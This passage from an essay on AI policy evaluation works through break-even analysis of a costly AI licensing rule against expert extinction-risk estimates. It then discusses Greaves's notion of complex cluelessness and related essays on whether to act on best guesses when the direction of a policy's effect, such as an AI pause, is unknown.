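Break-even analysis starts from the cost of a policy instead of its effect. The analyst works out the smallest reduction in risk that would justify the cost, then asks experts whether they expect the policy to achieve more than that. If a policy costs $C$ and preventing the catastrophe is worth $V$, the break-even reduction is

$$\Delta = \frac{C}{V}$$

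Suppose a country has 50 million people, and its government values each life at $4 million. If the government counts only its own citizens, avoiding extinction is worth $200 trillion. A licensing rule that costs $200 billion in total has to lower the probability of extinction by at least 0.1 percentage points to justify its cost. The table compares this rule with one that costs $2 billion, using the AI experts' and the superforecasters' baselines.

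| Cost of the rule | Break-even reduction | Share of a 3% baseline | Share of a 0.38% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 0.1 points | 3.3% | 26% |
| $2 billion | 0.001 points | 0.03% | 0.26% |

For someone who puts the baseline risk at 3%, any "substantial reduction" (20–60%) justifies the expensive rule, as do most mild reductions. Someone who puts it at 0.38% should reject the rule if the reduction is mild; if the reduction is substantial, they would need a numeric estimate to decide. The cheap rule breaks even at a reduction of less than 1% on either baseline, so an expert could correctly rate its effect as "little or no change" even when the rule is worthwhile.

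The threshold also depends on how much the government values future benefits. If the catastrophe would come in 50 years and the government discounts future benefits by 2% a year, the expensive rule has to cut the risk by 2.7 times as much, or 0.27 percentage points. That is 9% of a 3% baseline but 71% of a 0.38% baseline, which is above the top of the "substantial" range.

This method can spare experts some difficult estimates. An expert who thinks the expensive rule would remove somewhere between 5% and 50% of a 3% risk can't choose between "mild" and "substantial", but can confidently say it would do better than break even. A category is enough for a decision if its boundary is at the break-even point. A different policy would need a different boundary, so no fixed scale works for every decision.

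The experts have to compare their average estimate with the threshold, because a rule that will probably beat it can still raise the risk on average, as can a rule judged "probably a mild reduction".

Break-even analysis is least useful when people disagree about $V$. If the government also counted all future lives, as Bostrom does, almost any reduction in risk would justify the cost. The decision would then depend on whether the policy reduces it at all, which may be the hardest thing to know.

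### When nobody knows the direction

Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), distinguishes two ways of not knowing an action's consequences. In one, illustrated by helping someone across the road, the action changes who meets whom, and so which children are born, perhaps including a future dictator. Not helping could also lead to a dictator's birth, and we have no reason to think either choice is more likely to do so, so these possibilities cancel out when we calculate the expected effect of helping.

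Complex cluelessness, as Greaves calls it, is harder to deal with. It arises when we have some reasons to think that one option's further consequences would be much better, other reasons to think the same of the other option, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's main example is a charity that distributes bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, and there are reasonable arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. These arguments aren't symmetric, so we can't assume they cancel out. Greaves says that large policy decisions, such as whether to go to war, have the same structure.

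Some people may be unable to make even an ordinal judgment about restrictions on AI. *Should you go with your best guess?* (DiGiovanni, 2025) considers someone deciding whether to campaign for a pause in AI development. A pause could give researchers time to make AI safer and governments time to prepare. It could also come too early to improve safety much, or hold back only the careful developers. After a lot of thought, this person can't say that a pause is more likely to lower existential risk than to raise it, but doesn't think the two are equally likely either.

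One way to represent such a belief is with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose an expert could defend any estimate of the licensing rule's effect from a fall of one percentage point to a rise of half a point. If cost isn't an issue, adopting the rule is better on some of these estimates and rejecting it is better on others. Greaves considers three principles for such cases:

| An option is permissible if | Verdict on adopting or rejecting the rule |
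|---|---|
| No alternative is better on every estimate | Both are permissible |
| No alternative is better on any estimate | Neither is permissible |
| The estimates agree that no alternative is better | Indeterminate for both |

None of them settles what the minister should do. Greaves tentatively prefers the third, because it best explains why such choices feel so uncomfortable. If both options were simply permissible, we could pick one at random and stop worrying, as we do when two options are equally good.

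An unknown direction is also different from "little or no change". If the expert thought the rule had no effect on average, adding a safeguard that removed 0.1 points of risk would make the rule worthwhile. If the estimates run from −1 to +0.5 points, the safeguard shifts them to −1.1 to +0.4, and the direction is still unknown. DiGiovanni makes a similar point about a petition for a pause whose signatures grow from about 34,000 to 40,000. The extra signatures are evidence for a pause, but too little to settle the direction of its effect. Research that answers only the easier questions has the same limitation.

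The obvious reply is that the minister has to do something, and rejecting the rule is a choice too. Greaves describes a sceptic who thinks rational people settle on one probability for each possibility, by whatever means, and choose the option with the best expected result. Greaves accepts that the sceptic may be right. Lewis (2023) reports in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* that Andreas Mogensen considers this view naive, because we can't reasonably reduce such deep uncertainty to a precise value.

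*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026) defends best guesses by distinguishing cluelessness from ordinary difficulty. Someone who finds a question very hard may still answer it after more thought. Cluelessness in the philosophical sense is the much stronger claim that nobody could realistically form a reasonable judgment, however carefully they investigated. The essay also argues that a particular probability can be the most reasonable one even if we have no procedure for finding it. For example, we can reasonably expect a nuclear war to be bad overall even though we can't trace all its consequences.

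One commenter imagines an opponent who has the same evidence but judges that starting a nuclear war would be good in the long run, and asks why anyone should trust one judgment over the other. The essay's author replies that no neutral procedure can settle this or any other philosophical question, so we have to examine the arguments. That is a good answer when one side's arguments are clearly better, as with nuclear war, but it is less helpful with the licensing rule, where informed people may weigh accidents against concentrated power quite differently.

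The essay also proposes that actions with good visible effects are more likely than not to have good long-run effects. If so, evidence that licensing prevents accidents would be some reason to expect it to lower existential risk. But the commenter notes that this is only one more consideration to weigh.

DiGiovanni instead proposes going only as far as the evidence supports and deciding on other grounds. A minister who can't tell whether licensing raises or lowers existential risk might still adopt it because it prevents ordinary accidents, or reject it because it is unfair to small companies. The minister doesn't have to invent a probability, but existential risk no longer guides the decision.

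An expert who gives a best guess can also report how uncertain it is, for example "a fall of 0.25 percentage points, but I could defend anything from a fall of one point to a rise of half a point." With a baseline of 4%, that best guess is a relative cut of about 6%. On the five-step scale, the expert would answer "mild reduction", as would an expert who was certain that risk would fall.
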